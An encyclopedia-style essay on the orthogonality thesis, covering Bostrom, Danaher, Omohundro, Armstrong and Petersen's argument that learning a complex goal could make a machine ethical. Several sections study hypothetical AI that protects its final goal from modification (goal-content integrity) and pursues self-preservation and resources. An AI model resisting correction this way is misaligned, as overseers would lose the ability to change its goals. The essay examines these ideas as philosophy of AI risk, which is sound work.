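# The orthogonality thesis in academic philosophy since 2015

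## The thesis and what the debate of 2008 to 2015 left open

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named the thesis and gave it its standard wording in 2012, while studying the dangers of machines far more capable than people. If he is right, we can't infer from a machine's intelligence that it will treat people well. Philosophers and AI researchers debated the idea from 2008 to 2015, beginning before it had a name. Academic philosophers reopened the debate in new papers from 2017, often taking up questions that earlier writers had noticed but set aside.

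### What the thesis claims

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, wrote that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", and that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go together with "more or less any final goal". This can be pictured as a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, where each point is a possible agent. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, a blog post written soon after the paper appeared, the philosopher John Danaher (2012) noted that the relevant sense of "orthogonal" comes from statistics and computer science, where it describes properties that can vary independently.

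Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Later writers call this instrumental intelligence because it can serve whatever goals an agent has. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it serves a further goal. Filing a tax return, one of Bostrom's examples, is an instrumental goal for most adults, who do it only to stay out of trouble.

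The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a machine whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. It might learn metallurgy, buy factories and negotiate with suppliers, but only as means to that goal. Bostrom also imagined machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate digits of pi forever.

Bostrom wrote "more or less" to allow for exceptions he thought minor. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A set of goals may also count as an agent's own only if it is connected to the agent's decision-making, which again takes some processing power. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom restated the thesis with similar exceptions in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the online reading-group guide *Superintelligence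 9* lists them.

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague, conceded more bluntly in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) that the thesis "taken literally, is false". One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would become if it were more intelligent. (A Gödel statement is roughly a true sentence that a given reasoning system cannot prove, so the statement the agent wants to prove changes whenever the agent improves.) Another is a goal so long that writing it down would use up five planets' worth of material. He therefore limited the thesis to goals of feasible complexity that do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. This weakens the thesis only slightly, since the goals people worry about, including making paperclips, meet both conditions.

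The phrase "in principle" makes the thesis a claim about logical possibility. Bostrom added in a footnote that even engineers who knew how to build a superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest) might find it hard in practice to give it a chosen goal.

### Bostrom's reasons and Danaher's doubts

Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly, and much of what he wrote removes reasons for doubting it. He began with the habit of reading human motives into nonhuman things. He argued that human minds form a small cluster in the space of possible minds, and that the differences between people look large only because people have little else to compare them with. He borrowed an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that old science fiction magazines showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses,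 as if any creature would find a woman attractive. An artificial mind need not even care about food, injury or offspring, as an evolved alien probably would.

Bostrom comes closest to a positive argument when he remarks that a procedure for finding the best plan can be used for any goal. Route-planning software, for example, works equally well for an ambulance and a getaway car. Danaher complained that the whole case rests on the premise that intelligence and goals are independent, and that Bostrom only answered objections to this premise and never formally defended it. That seems slightly harsh, because the remark about search does support the thesis for any agent whose planning machinery is separate from its goal. But it leaves open whether every highly intelligent agent could have that structure.

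Bostrom gave the most attention to an objection about beliefs that motivate. Danaher laid it out in steps: more intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, including moral ones; an agent with accurate moral beliefs will want to act on them; and those beliefs rule out certain goals. On this argument, the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is that there are some final goals it cannot have.

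The second step fails if the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, is true. On this theory, beliefs alone cannot move an agent to act, and it always needs some desire as well. Someone may believe there is water in the glass and still not drink because she is not thirsty. Similarly, on this theory, a machine could believe every moral truth and go on making paperclips.

Many philosophers reject the Humean theory, however, and Bostrom was careful not to depend on it. He said that the thesis can draw support from the theory but does not presuppose it, and he gave three ways in which the thesis could survive if Hume were wrong:

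- The agent might have standing desires so strong that they override whatever motivation its beliefs supply.
- Even unlimited intelligence might not require an agent to acquire the particular beliefs that motivate by themselves.
- Someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

Danaher found the last of these arguments circular. Bostrom explained only that it would work if such a system could be built to pursue any given final goal, but whether that can be done is the point in dispute. Danaher also doubted the appeal to overriding desires. He thought that if moral beliefs motivate at all, they should motivate strongly, since giving decisive reasons seems to be part of their character.

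Danaher changed his mind somewhat about the remaining reply. In 2012 he thought that having accurate beliefs was simply part of being intelligent, but in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (Danaher 2014) he found the reply harder to defeat. He compared it to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection rewards survival and so need not produce minds that reliably form true beliefs. A machine might likewise be very good at achieving its goals while missing truths that make no difference to its success. This is probably Bostrom's best reply. A paperclip maximizer that deals with people has to know what they believe about justice, but it can know that without having any true beliefs about justice itself.

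Another objection appeals to rationality. Derek Parfit described a man who cares in the normal way about his future pleasures and pains, except that he never cares about those that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit held that this is irrational. Bostrom did not dispute that, but replied that the man need not be unintelligent, because he could plan perfectly well around his odd preference. Bostrom argued similarly that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, an agent might have flawless instrumental skill and still lack some other faculty needed to grasp them.

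Danaher called this "a dubious definitional game". He argued that if Parfit's example works at all, it is because anyone really good at prediction and planning could not stay indifferent to his own future Tuesdays. Bostrom had already made exceptions for goals that do not fit with very low intelligence, and Danaher asked why some goals should not also be incompatible with very high intelligence.

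Bostrom defined intelligence narrowly because he wanted to know what powerful systems would do. A system can fail every standard of good reasoning about ends and still be extremely powerful, so instrumental skill is the sensible thing to measure for that purpose. But a definition cannot settle whether a mind could reach the highest levels of instrumental skill without also acquiring other reflective abilities, and Danaher's complaint stands on that narrower question.

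Danaher did not reject the thesis, and he suggested another argument for something like it. If nihilism is true, and intelligent beings come to see that no goal is rationally required, then high intelligence would leave the choice of goals open. In 2014 he said that he was inclined to accept some version of the moral objection, but that there were good arguments against it, and that given the stakes people should proceed "as if" the thesis were true.

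### Why an agent would keep its goal

A separate argument concerns what an agent does once it has a goal. It goes back to *The Basic AI Drives*, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro posted in 2007 and published in a conference volume in February 2008. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless someone deliberately counteracted them, including tendencies to state their goals as utility functions and to protect those functions from modification.

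A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number stating how much the agent values it. An agent that follows one picks the action with the highest expected utility. For each action *a* it takes every outcome *o* that might result, multiplies the value of that outcome by its probability, and adds up the products:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008, Omohundro argued that a machine would end up working like this because inconsistent preferences waste resources. His example was a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without getting anywhere better by her own standards. A system that examines itself for such inconsistencies will try to remove them, and according to a standard theorem in economics,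 an agent without them behaves as if it were maximising some expected utility. Bostrom was less sure that agents would be under pressure to do this, since an agent that never meets anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and may save effort.

Bostrom uses the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's tendency to protect its final goal. The agent has an instrumental reason to keep that goal unchanged, because if the goal changed, the agent's future actions would serve the new goal instead.

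Numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose a paperclip maximizer can rewrite its own goal and is considering a switch to thumbtacks. Its utility function simply counts paperclips. If it keeps its goal, it expects to make 1,000,000 clips. If it switches, its later self will turn the factories over to thumbtacks, and it expects a total of only 10,000 clips, those it finishes before the changeover. Both options get their score from the function the machine has now:

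| Choice | Expected paperclips | Utility by the present goal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Switch to thumbtacks | 10,000 | 10,000 |

So the machine keeps its paperclip goal. The switch might also produce a million thumbtacks, which a thumbtack maximizer would value, but they add nothing to the score because the machine making the decision does not yet value thumbtacks. The argument requires only that the machine predict what it would do after the change and judge that prediction by its present standard. The machine does not need to be emotionally attached to its goal or to value staying the same.

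Omohundro's examples have the same structure. An agent that loves books has reason to guard against an arsonist who would turn it into an agent that burns them. In Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot resists an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom thought that for software, goal-content integrity was in a sense more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to care about any one copy as long as something with its goal carries on. Both also listed situations in which an agent would serve its current goal better by changing it. The thumbtack case would be one of these only if switching goals somehow led to more than 1,000,000 clips.

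### Hume, Kant and the hope for benevolence

The philosopher David Chalmers framed the question in 2010 as a choice between Hume and Kant. If Hume is right, a system can have any values, however intelligent and rational it is. Kant thought that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant is right and rationality increases with intelligence, a series of machines that each design a more intelligent successor should become morally better with each generation.

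Chalmers saw that the later machines might then have better values, but that their designers would find it harder to fix those values in advance, since a sufficiently intelligent successor might reject the values it had inherited as irrational. He leaned towards Hume's view, though he was not certain. He also pointed out that systems that keep their values separate from their reasoning are certainly possible, at least on a limited scale, but that it is not obvious that all AI systems will have that structure, or that human beings have it. Bostrom's brief treatment does not answer this point.

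Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, argued against relying on intelligence to produce goodwill. Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarised the argument from a talk by Joshua Fox. People often behave well because others can watch, punish and reward them, and humans may be unable to do any of this to a superintelligence. The content of a machine's goals does not ensure benevolence either. Most possible arrangements of the universe's atoms leave no room for human life, so a goal that does not specifically provide for people will probably favour an arrangement without them.

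Lincoln Cannon agreed that engineers should not count on benevolence appearing by itself, but he doubted Fox's claim that a superintelligence would not learn to adjust its goals. Human minds and even ordinary computer programs, he argued, already have competing goals and shift between them according to context. He asked whether an intelligence too inflexible to do that would qualify as a superintelligence. His blog post does not show that flexible goals would drift towards kindness, but it briefly raises a doubt that academic philosophers later developed at length.

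### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong offered the most detailed defence of the thesis. He set moral realism aside as a dispute that no experiment can currently resolve, and treated the thesis as a mostly empirical claim about which goals people could put into a machine. He argued first about theoretical agents, then about machines that people might build.

Armstrong started with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. The model works the same way for any signal, so in theory great intelligence can serve any measurable goal. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagined asking an agent with AIXI's impossible resources to design a machine that could run in our world and would pursue some goal G. If the design can succeed, a highly intelligent real-world agent with goal G can exist. Anyone who denies this has to say that for some G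 every such attempt must fail, even one by a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources.

Armstrong thought that was an extraordinarily strong claim, and for a goal like making paperclips it does look strong. But the argument persuades by making the denial of the thesis seem too strong to accept. A Kantian who thinks she has a proof that no sufficiently rational agent can hold goal G would accept it, and would add that a million years of trying would not make such an agent possible.

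Armstrong next considered machines of roughly human ability. He said the thesis is trivially true if designers write a utility function directly into the program, because they can replace that function and leave the rest alone. But neural networks, evolved programs and human beings do not work like that, so he also argued from the range of human goals. Humans have wanted many different things, from sainthood to the pleasure of watching public executions, and if people can build human-level AI at all, they can presumably build it with any goal that some human has had.

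To go beyond that range, he pointed out that people with a gun to their heads will work hard at almost any task, and that the threat does not make them less intelligent. A programmer could build both the threatener and the threatened into one system, with a simple component that measures progress towards G and punishes failure, and a capable component whose overriding goal is to avoid the punishment.

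Armstrong distinguished two ways the thesis might fail for superhuman machines. The weaker is that some large categories of goals are out of reach for any superintelligence that humans design. The stronger, which he called convergence, is that all such machines end up with one of a small set of goals. He argued that designers who want their machine to have a particular goal, and who know it may drift away from that goal, will use every method they have to prevent the drift. Convergence, he argued, requires all of these methods to fail.

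Armstrong added an argument from oracles. An oracle is a superintelligent system that only answers questions, and does so accurately. If one could exist, its owners could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the one that best served G. The combined system would pursue G with superhuman skill. This argument is hard to answer for anyone who thinks that predictive power depends on having the right goals. But it assumes that such power can be separated from the system that has it and used for another system's goals. A critic who thinks that the highest kinds of understanding involve reflecting on one's ends would question that assumption. Armstrong admitted that his arguments work less well against the weaker possibility, and that he had raised the likelihood of the thesis for machines people could actually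 build but had not proved it.

### Possible, likely, stable

People on both sides often ran together three claims about superintelligent agents with strange goals. The first is that such an agent is possible, the second is that it is likely, given how people will in fact build AI, and the third is that it would keep its goal as it learned more and improved itself. The first claim can be true even if the other two are false, just as a pencil can stand on its point although it is unlikely to be found that way and would soon fall over.

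The early defences are mainly about what is possible, as Bostrom's wording and his footnote about practical difficulty show. Armstrong wrote that he was discussing whether certain agents can exist, and that he would not try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely in any dynamical sense. He also noted that a specific team would build the first AI systems with specific methods, and would probably aim for a narrow range of possible goals. He concluded that, for designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

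The early papers contain only short remarks on how likely machines are to have particular goals. Bostrom wrote that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Armstrong asked why faulty engineering should narrow the range of goals machines end up with when it could just as well widen it. Neither estimated how often any real method of building AI would produce a given goal, and in 2013 there was little to base an estimate on.

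The claim that an agent's goals stay stable had a separate argument, goal-content integrity, which Armstrong relied on when he argued against convergence. That argument assumes an agent that already has a definite final goal and judges every option by it, so it cannot show that an advanced machine will be such an agent.

An objection to one of these claims may not affect the others. Showing that realistic development would almost never produce paperclip maximizers would not count against Bostrom's thesis as he worded it, although it would give people much less reason to fear them. Whether the risk argument depends on the thesis is also open to question. Danaher thought that Bostrom's warning about unfriendly machines rested more on instrumental convergence than on the orthogonality thesis. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of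 the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

The later papers took up questions that this exchange had left open. Steve Petersen asked where a complex goal gets its content. "Make paperclips" is short enough to write down, but a goal that involves human welfare is not, and a machine would have to work out much of what such a goal means. Wolfhart Totschnig challenged the reasoning in the paperclip example by asking whether a fully autonomous machine would revise its final goal. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon asked which notion of intelligence is meant, since the thesis concerns instrumental skill while the fear of superintelligence may draw on something closer to human intelligence.

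The last question is whether moral knowledge motivates, and it depends on two views in ethics. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby at least somewhat motivated to do it. If both are true, a superintelligence that discovered the moral truth would be at least somewhat motivated to act on it. Anyone who concludes that the machine would behave well must also show that it would make this discovery and that the motivation would outweigh its other goals.

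## Whether learning a complex goal would make a machine ethical

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Steve Petersen (2016), a philosopher at Niagara University, argued that a machine with a complicated goal would have to learn what the goal was, and that the reasoning this required might turn into moral reasoning. He doubted that such a machine could start with a perfectly clear goal, as Bostrom's paperclip maximizer does. Petersen described himself as playing devil's advocate, and he relied as far as he could on claims Bostrom already accepted. The chapter appeared in the collection *Robot Ethics 2.0* in 2017.

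The argument has seven steps. Petersen credits five of them to Bostrom:

1. Most final goals, including "maximize paperclips", leave a great deal unsettled.
2. Designers cannot settle all of it in advance, so a machine with such a goal must learn what the goal is.
3. The best way to learn a final goal is to look for the version of it that fits best with everything else the machine believes and wants.
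4. A coherent agent does not work against the final goals it will have in the future.
5. Its future includes every copy or descendant that carries its goals on, as well as the machine itself.

He adds the other two himself:

6. The same connection runs backwards, so the machine must also take account of the goals of the people who made it, and through them of everyone else's.
7. Forming a coherent goal out of everyone's goals is ethical reasoning, or very close to it.

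If all of this is right, a superintelligence with a complex goal will probably end up ethical even if nobody designed it to be, though Petersen allowed that one with a simple goal might not. He also gave Bostrom a little too much credit, because the idea that Bostrom's favoured method of value learning amounts to a search for coherence is Petersen's own interpretation.

### What counts as a paperclip

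An order to maximize paperclips doesn't specify which objects count as paperclips. Petersen asks whether staples, C-clamps, clips 20 nanometres long, clips that would snap in use, and clips in a computer simulation would count. The answers would matter to a machine turning a planet into clips, since it could make far more of them if tiny ones counted. He also asks whether something is still a paperclip if nobody could ever clip paper with it because the machine has used up all the paper and all the people. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine has a reason not to use them up.

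Designers could answer some of these questions beforehand, but many would remain. Showing the machine a sample clip and asking for more things like it wouldn't help much, because the machine would still need a criterion for which similarities matter. An object can resemble the sample in its history, or in the dust on its surface. Bostrom made a similar point about human values in his 2014 book. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it using mathematical operators and memory addresses, and philosophers can't agree on a definition even in ordinary words.

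Petersen concludes that the machine must learn its goal, but this doesn't quite follow. An instruction in English can be vague even when the program that carries it out is precise. Suppose engineers use photographs to train a program that scores objects for how much they look like paperclips. The program will give every object a score, including C-clamps and nanoscale clips, and a planner can maximize that score without working out what the engineers meant. Training has settled the questions the engineers left open, probably in ways nobody would have chosen. Petersen needs a machine that treats those questions as open. Some designs would do so, but a vague instruction doesn't guarantee it.

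### Hume's dilemma

It is easy to see how a machine could learn an instrumental goal. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero learned what else to value by the standard of winning. It came to value its queen because it won more often when it kept the queen, but it would sacrifice the queen if that won the game.

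A final goal has no further goal behind it that could serve as a standard for revising it. If the paperclip maximizer revises its goal for a reason, the old goal must have fallen short by some other standard that the machine already accepted, and that standard was its real final goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary, like the effect of a cosmic ray on a circuit, and does not count as learning. Either way, the machine seems not to have learned a final goal. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, because it motivates Hume's view that beliefs cannot change what an agent wants unless the agent already has some other goal.

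People seem to learn final goals all the time. In Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, Ebenezer Scrooge starts out valuing money and ends up valuing good cheer, and readers think he has improved, not merely changed. A follower of Hume can say that Scrooge wanted happiness throughout and only found a better way of getting it. Petersen, following Aristotle, replies that happiness is too vague a goal to be much help until someone gives a clearer account of it. When a goal is that vague, there is no sharp line between working out what it is and finding the means to it.

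Specificationism, a view in ethics, builds on this observation. Its defenders, who include Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins, hold that people can reason about their ends by making them more definite. For example, a couple who want "a proper holiday" might discover, after discussing their options, that they want a week of walking. They did not start with an exact description of a proper holiday that they could have tested the walking against.

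Someone who fills in a vague goal needs a way to tell good versions from bad ones, and Petersen proposes overall coherence. Coherence reasoning means adjusting beliefs and goals together until they support one another as well as possible, with none held fixed. A goal that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres is incoherent, so the machine has to give up part of it. The machine also cannot coherently aim to make clips from a material that it believes doesn't exist. Goals can guide beliefs too, since a machine that suspects stronger, lighter clips would serve its goal has a reason to study materials science.

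In the earlier chapter Petersen held that coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself. A Humean can fairly object that a machine which drops goals when they don't cohere is behaving as if coherence were what it wanted most. Petersen more or less accepted this in 2020, writing that we could call maximal coherence such an agent's true, fixed final goal and its ultimate "umpire". He added that no agent could seek coherence purely for its own sake, because it must already be trying to get something else, such as food or images of paperclips. This concedes a good deal to Hume, because if the machine needs some wants to begin with, where its reasoning ends up will depend partly on which wants its designers gave it.

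### A rule for learning a utility function

Petersen's main example of a machine that learns its goal goes back to Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that has a pool of possible utility functions, with a probability attached to each, in place of a single fixed one. LessWrong's *Value learning* compares this agent to AIXI, the idealised reward-maximizer that Armstrong used in defending the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom adapted the proposal in 2014 and called his version AI-VL. In Petersen's notation, the machine estimates the value of a possible world like this:

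Û(*w*) = Σ Uᵢ(*w*) × P(ν(Uᵢ) | *w*)

The symbols mean the following:

- *w* is a possible world, a complete way that things might turn out.
- Uᵢ is one of the candidate utility functions, and Uᵢ(*w*) is the value it gives to that world.
- ν is the value criterion, the test that a utility function has to pass to be the right one, and ν(Uᵢ) is the statement that Uᵢ passes.
- P(ν(Uᵢ) | *w*) is the probability that Uᵢ passes, given that the world is *w*.
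- Σ adds up the products for all the candidates in the pool.
- Û(*w*) is the total, which is the machine's estimate of how valuable that world is.

The machine then picks the action with the highest expected utility, using Û(*w*) as the value of each outcome. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer. The right utility function depends on whether the customer is at home or at work, so the drone should change its estimate of what is valuable when it finds out where the customer is.

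Uncertainty about the goal doesn't automatically make a machine cautious. Suppose the paperclip maximizer gives a 10% probability to a function that counts every clip-shaped object and 90% to one that counts only clips that can hold paper. It can make either 1,000,000 nanoscale clips or 50,000 ordinary ones. The estimated value of the nanoscale clips is 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 0, or 100,000. The ordinary clips count under both functions, so their estimated value is 50,000. The machine therefore makes the nanoscale clips, although it is 90% sure that they are worthless. Its designers could prevent this by rescaling each function so that its best available outcome scores 1, which would give the ordinary clips an estimated value of 0.905 and the nanoscale clips 0.1. The machine's decision therefore depends on a scale that somebody has to choose.

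Petersen acknowledges that AI-VL is far from usable. Nobody could compute it for a realistic pool of functions, and nobody knows how to write a detailed value criterion or how the machine should update its probabilities. He also admits that the criterion looks like the real final goal, which would mean the machine has not escaped Hume's dilemma. Bostrom agreed that this kind of learning changes the machine's beliefs about its goal but not the goal itself. In his example, a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values he has described in a sealed envelope can learn a great deal about those values while keeping the same goal.

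Petersen points out that this machine would have little reason to harm people while it was finding out what the envelope contains, since harming them would probably go against the contents. But that depends on who fills the envelope. A paperclip company could put its own order inside, and the machine would then correctly learn that it should make paperclips.

Petersen regards AI-VL as coherence reasoning because the machine uses its beliefs to work out its goals and its goals to decide which beliefs to form. The comparison is rather loose, because coherence reasoning is supposed to hold nothing fixed and the criterion ν in the formula never changes.

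### Coherence as a sum

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, defined coherence precisely enough to calculate it. They start with a set of elements, which can be beliefs, goals, actions or anything else that may fit together well or badly, and sort them into an accepted set and a rejected set. A positive constraint links two elements that fit together, and is satisfied when both are accepted or both are rejected. A negative constraint links two elements that conflict, and is satisfied when one is accepted and the other is rejected. Each constraint has a weight. The coherence of a sorting, W, is the sum of the weights of the constraints it satisfies, and the best sorting has the highest W.

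In an invented example, the paperclip maximizer has to decide whether tiny clips count as paperclips. It has evidence from offices, order forms and factory tests. It believes that people want clips to hold paper and that a tiny clip takes far less metal than an ordinary one. It is considering two versions of its goal, "useful clips" and "any clip shape". In both sortings in the table, the machine accepts the evidence and both beliefs, but it accepts a different version of the goal in each.

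| Constraint | Kind | Weight | Accept "useful clips" | Accept "any clip shape" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence supports the belief that people want clips to hold paper | Positive | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The evidence supports the belief that tiny clips take less metal | Positive | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The belief about what people want fits "useful clips" | Positive | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The belief about metal fits "any clip shape" | Positive | 2 | 0 | 2 |
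| "Useful clips" conflicts with "any clip shape" | Negative | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Coherence (W) | | 23 possible | 21 | 19 |

The machine settles on useful clips, and no other sorting of these five elements scores above 21. Petersen hopes for this kind of result, but it depends on the weights. If the fit between cheap metal and "any clip shape" has a weight of 6 instead of 2, "any clip shape" wins by 23 to 21. The definition of coherence does not specify which weight is right.

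The method also needs a starting point. W depends only on whether linked elements are on the same side, so swapping the accepted and rejected sets would not change the score. If the machine swapped them in the winning sorting, it would reject all its evidence, accept "any clip shape", and still score 21. To rule this out, designers would have to make the machine accept something from the outset, such as what it observes. This fits Petersen's later remark that nobody can seek coherence alone.

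Five elements can be sorted in only 32 ways, but Thagard and Verbeurgt calculate that a hundred can be sorted in more than 10³⁰. They prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can find the best sorting in every case, though there are good ways to approximate it. So even a superintelligence might have to settle for a sorting that is good but not the best, and two machines with the same beliefs and weights could end up with different goals. Petersen said he was inspired by such work but had come to lean towards an alternative, for which he referred readers to a book on minimum description length, the idea that the best account of some data is the one that allows the shortest description of the data.

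### Hortense and her Tuesdays

Nothing so far gives the machine a reason to care about people. Petersen looks for a reason in what makes an agent the same agent over time. He begins with Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom had replied that such a man could still plan perfectly well. Petersen thinks the man would plan badly. He also thinks Bostrom's reply needs a sharp distinction between final and instrumental goals, and that this distinction blurs once goals are complex.

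To show why, he borrows Hortense, a character from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense books a painful operation for next Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. But she knows that when the day arrives, it will no longer be a future Tuesday, and she will be horrified and cancel. So she has to plot against a later self who will know every detail of her plan. She might, for example, hire thugs to carry her to the hospital by force. Petersen says that she seems to change her final goal twice a week. That violates goal-content integrity, so Hortense is bad at instrumental reasoning by Bostrom's standards. She could avoid the trouble by paying for the anaesthetic, but then she would be acting like everyone else.

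This partly supports Danaher's complaint about Bostrom's reply. But Street was defending the rationality of such indifference, and she described another person who has it without inner conflict. Because of an odd evolutionary history, he feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't mind it. Petersen agrees that this person is coherent, because the person always avoids distress and pain doesn't distress him on Tuesdays.

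Hortense's problem comes from wanting different things at different times, not from the strangeness of what she wants. A paperclip maximizer always wants the same thing, so it never has to work against itself. If Hortense were software, she could also escape her problem by rewriting herself on Monday so that she wouldn't mind the pain on Tuesday. Her case gives an agent a reason to make its present and future goals consistent, but no reason to prefer any particular goal.

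### From descendants to designers

Petersen next asks who an agent's future selves are. For a person the answer is usually obvious, but software can copy itself, swap memories and rebuild its own personality. Bostrom had suggested that a population of such programs might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. He thought that for some purposes it might be better to distinguish the processes in it by their final values than by their bodies or memories, and he called the results "teleological threads". A program that copies itself and then shuts down continues its thread if the copy has the same final goal.

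Petersen takes this as a first step towards ethics, which requires an agent to see others as on a par with itself. Thomas Nagel and Parfit had both tried to extend people's concern for their future selves to other people. The usual objection is that a person who makes a sacrifice for her own future gets the benefit later, whereas one who makes it for a stranger doesn't. That objection depends on a clear difference between oneself and others, and Petersen thinks software that can duplicate itself would make it obvious that there is no such difference in general.

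Petersen then applies the same reasoning to the machine's predecessors. The paperclip maximizer directs its successors towards its goals, and it can see that its predecessors, including its human designers, directed it towards theirs. Petersen thinks it hardly matters that the designers are made of carbon. So when the machine tries to work out its own goal, it should ask why they wanted paperclips. It will discover that they wanted something to hold paper together, and it will aim to make useful clips. If its designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her first boss at an office supply store, the machine will see that she too inherited her goals from others, and that no sharp line separates her goals from everyone else's.

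Petersen added this part of the argument, and it is hard to defend. The paperclip maximizer keeps its successors pursuing its goal because that leads to more paperclips. Its predecessors' actions are over, and respecting their intentions can't make those actions produce more paperclips. The reason for looking after successors therefore doesn't apply to predecessors.

Bostrom's definition creates a further problem. If processes belong to the same thread because they share a final goal, then the designers belong to the machine's thread only if the machine already has their goal. A machine that acquired a different goal through a training mistake would have started a new thread. Petersen can answer that a machine still learning its goal has no settled goal that would place it in any thread, and he says that at this stage "there are just a lot of goals". But then no thread connects the machine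 to its designers in particular, and it still needs a reason to care about what they wanted.

People who learn that natural selection shaped them to reproduce don't usually conclude that they ought to have as many children as possible. Petersen agreed in 2020, writing that nature imperfectly designed us to reproduce but that this doesn't make reproduction our one true final goal. Natural selection has no intentions, unlike a designer, but people can also understand someone's intentions for them without adopting them. A daughter can understand exactly why her parents hoped she would take over the family shop and still become a geologist. If their hopes matter to her, that is probably because she cares about her parents.

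In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung, a philosopher at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, says that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do and at writing ethics papers, and still have no motive to do what it ought. Knowing what the designers meant is less demanding than knowing what is right, and it is just as easy to imagine a machine that knows what they meant and doesn't care.

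Designers could close this gap by making their own intentions the value criterion. The machine's goal would then be to do whatever they meant, and everything it learned about them would change its behaviour. But it would comply because of how they built it, not because of teleological threads. Building such a criterion correctly is a large part of the problem that Petersen hoped the machine would solve by itself.

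### Whose goals count, and how much

If the machine does take everyone's goals into account, it will find that many of them conflict. Petersen expects it to handle these conflicts as it handles conflicts among its own goals, by looking for the most coherent combination. He compares the result to Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought harder. The comparison doesn't help him much, because designers might deliberately give a machine that goal, and Petersen needs the machine to arrive at something like it on its own.

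Coherence also doesn't require impartiality. In Thagard and Verbeurgt's model, the machine could give heavy weights to constraints connected with making clips and very small ones to those connected with a farmer's wish to keep his field. It could then reject the farmer's wish and still have a highly coherent set of goals. Even with fairer weights, the method rejects some elements, and these could easily include the goals of a small or unusual group. Petersen accepts Allan Gibbard's point that someone like the emperor Caligula could coherently aim to maximize suffering, so he also relies on the machine's beliefs about personal identity.

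A blurred line between oneself and others doesn't make everyone's goals equally important. A machine might care most about its exact copies, less about modified descendants and hardly at all about the people who designed it, with its concern declining gradually. Petersen has given the machine a reason not to draw an absolute boundary around itself. To show that it would be ethical, he also needs to argue that it should not give less weight to the goals of those less closely connected to it.

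### Simple goals and the estimate of 30%

Petersen's argument applies only to goals that a machine has to learn. He admitted that engineers might be able to specify one kind of paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and range of sizes, without telling the machine how to make it. If that goal were enough to get a superintelligence started, he wrote, "we would still be in serious trouble". This exception is large because Bostrom thought that simple goals would be easier to give a machine than human ones.

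He was inclined to think that a superintelligence with a truly simple goal might be impossible, though he did not claim to have shown it. He suggested three possible reasons. What an agent can do may help determine the content of its goal, so that an agent with a vast range of means must have a complicated goal. A simple reward signal may not be enough to give a system a mind. And a machine might have to reinterpret even a simple goal after a scientific revolution changed its picture of what the world contains. The first suggestion seems to confuse the length of a goal with the number of ways to pursue it. Checkmate takes one sentence to define, but a strong chess program can reach it in a huge number of ways.

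Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%. He explained that each of his claims was plausible but that all of them together were considerably less so. He didn't show a calculation. For illustration, if it is certain that "maximize paperclips" leaves questions open, and each of the other six steps independently has an 82% chance of being right, then the chance that all six are right is 0.82⁶, or about 0.30.

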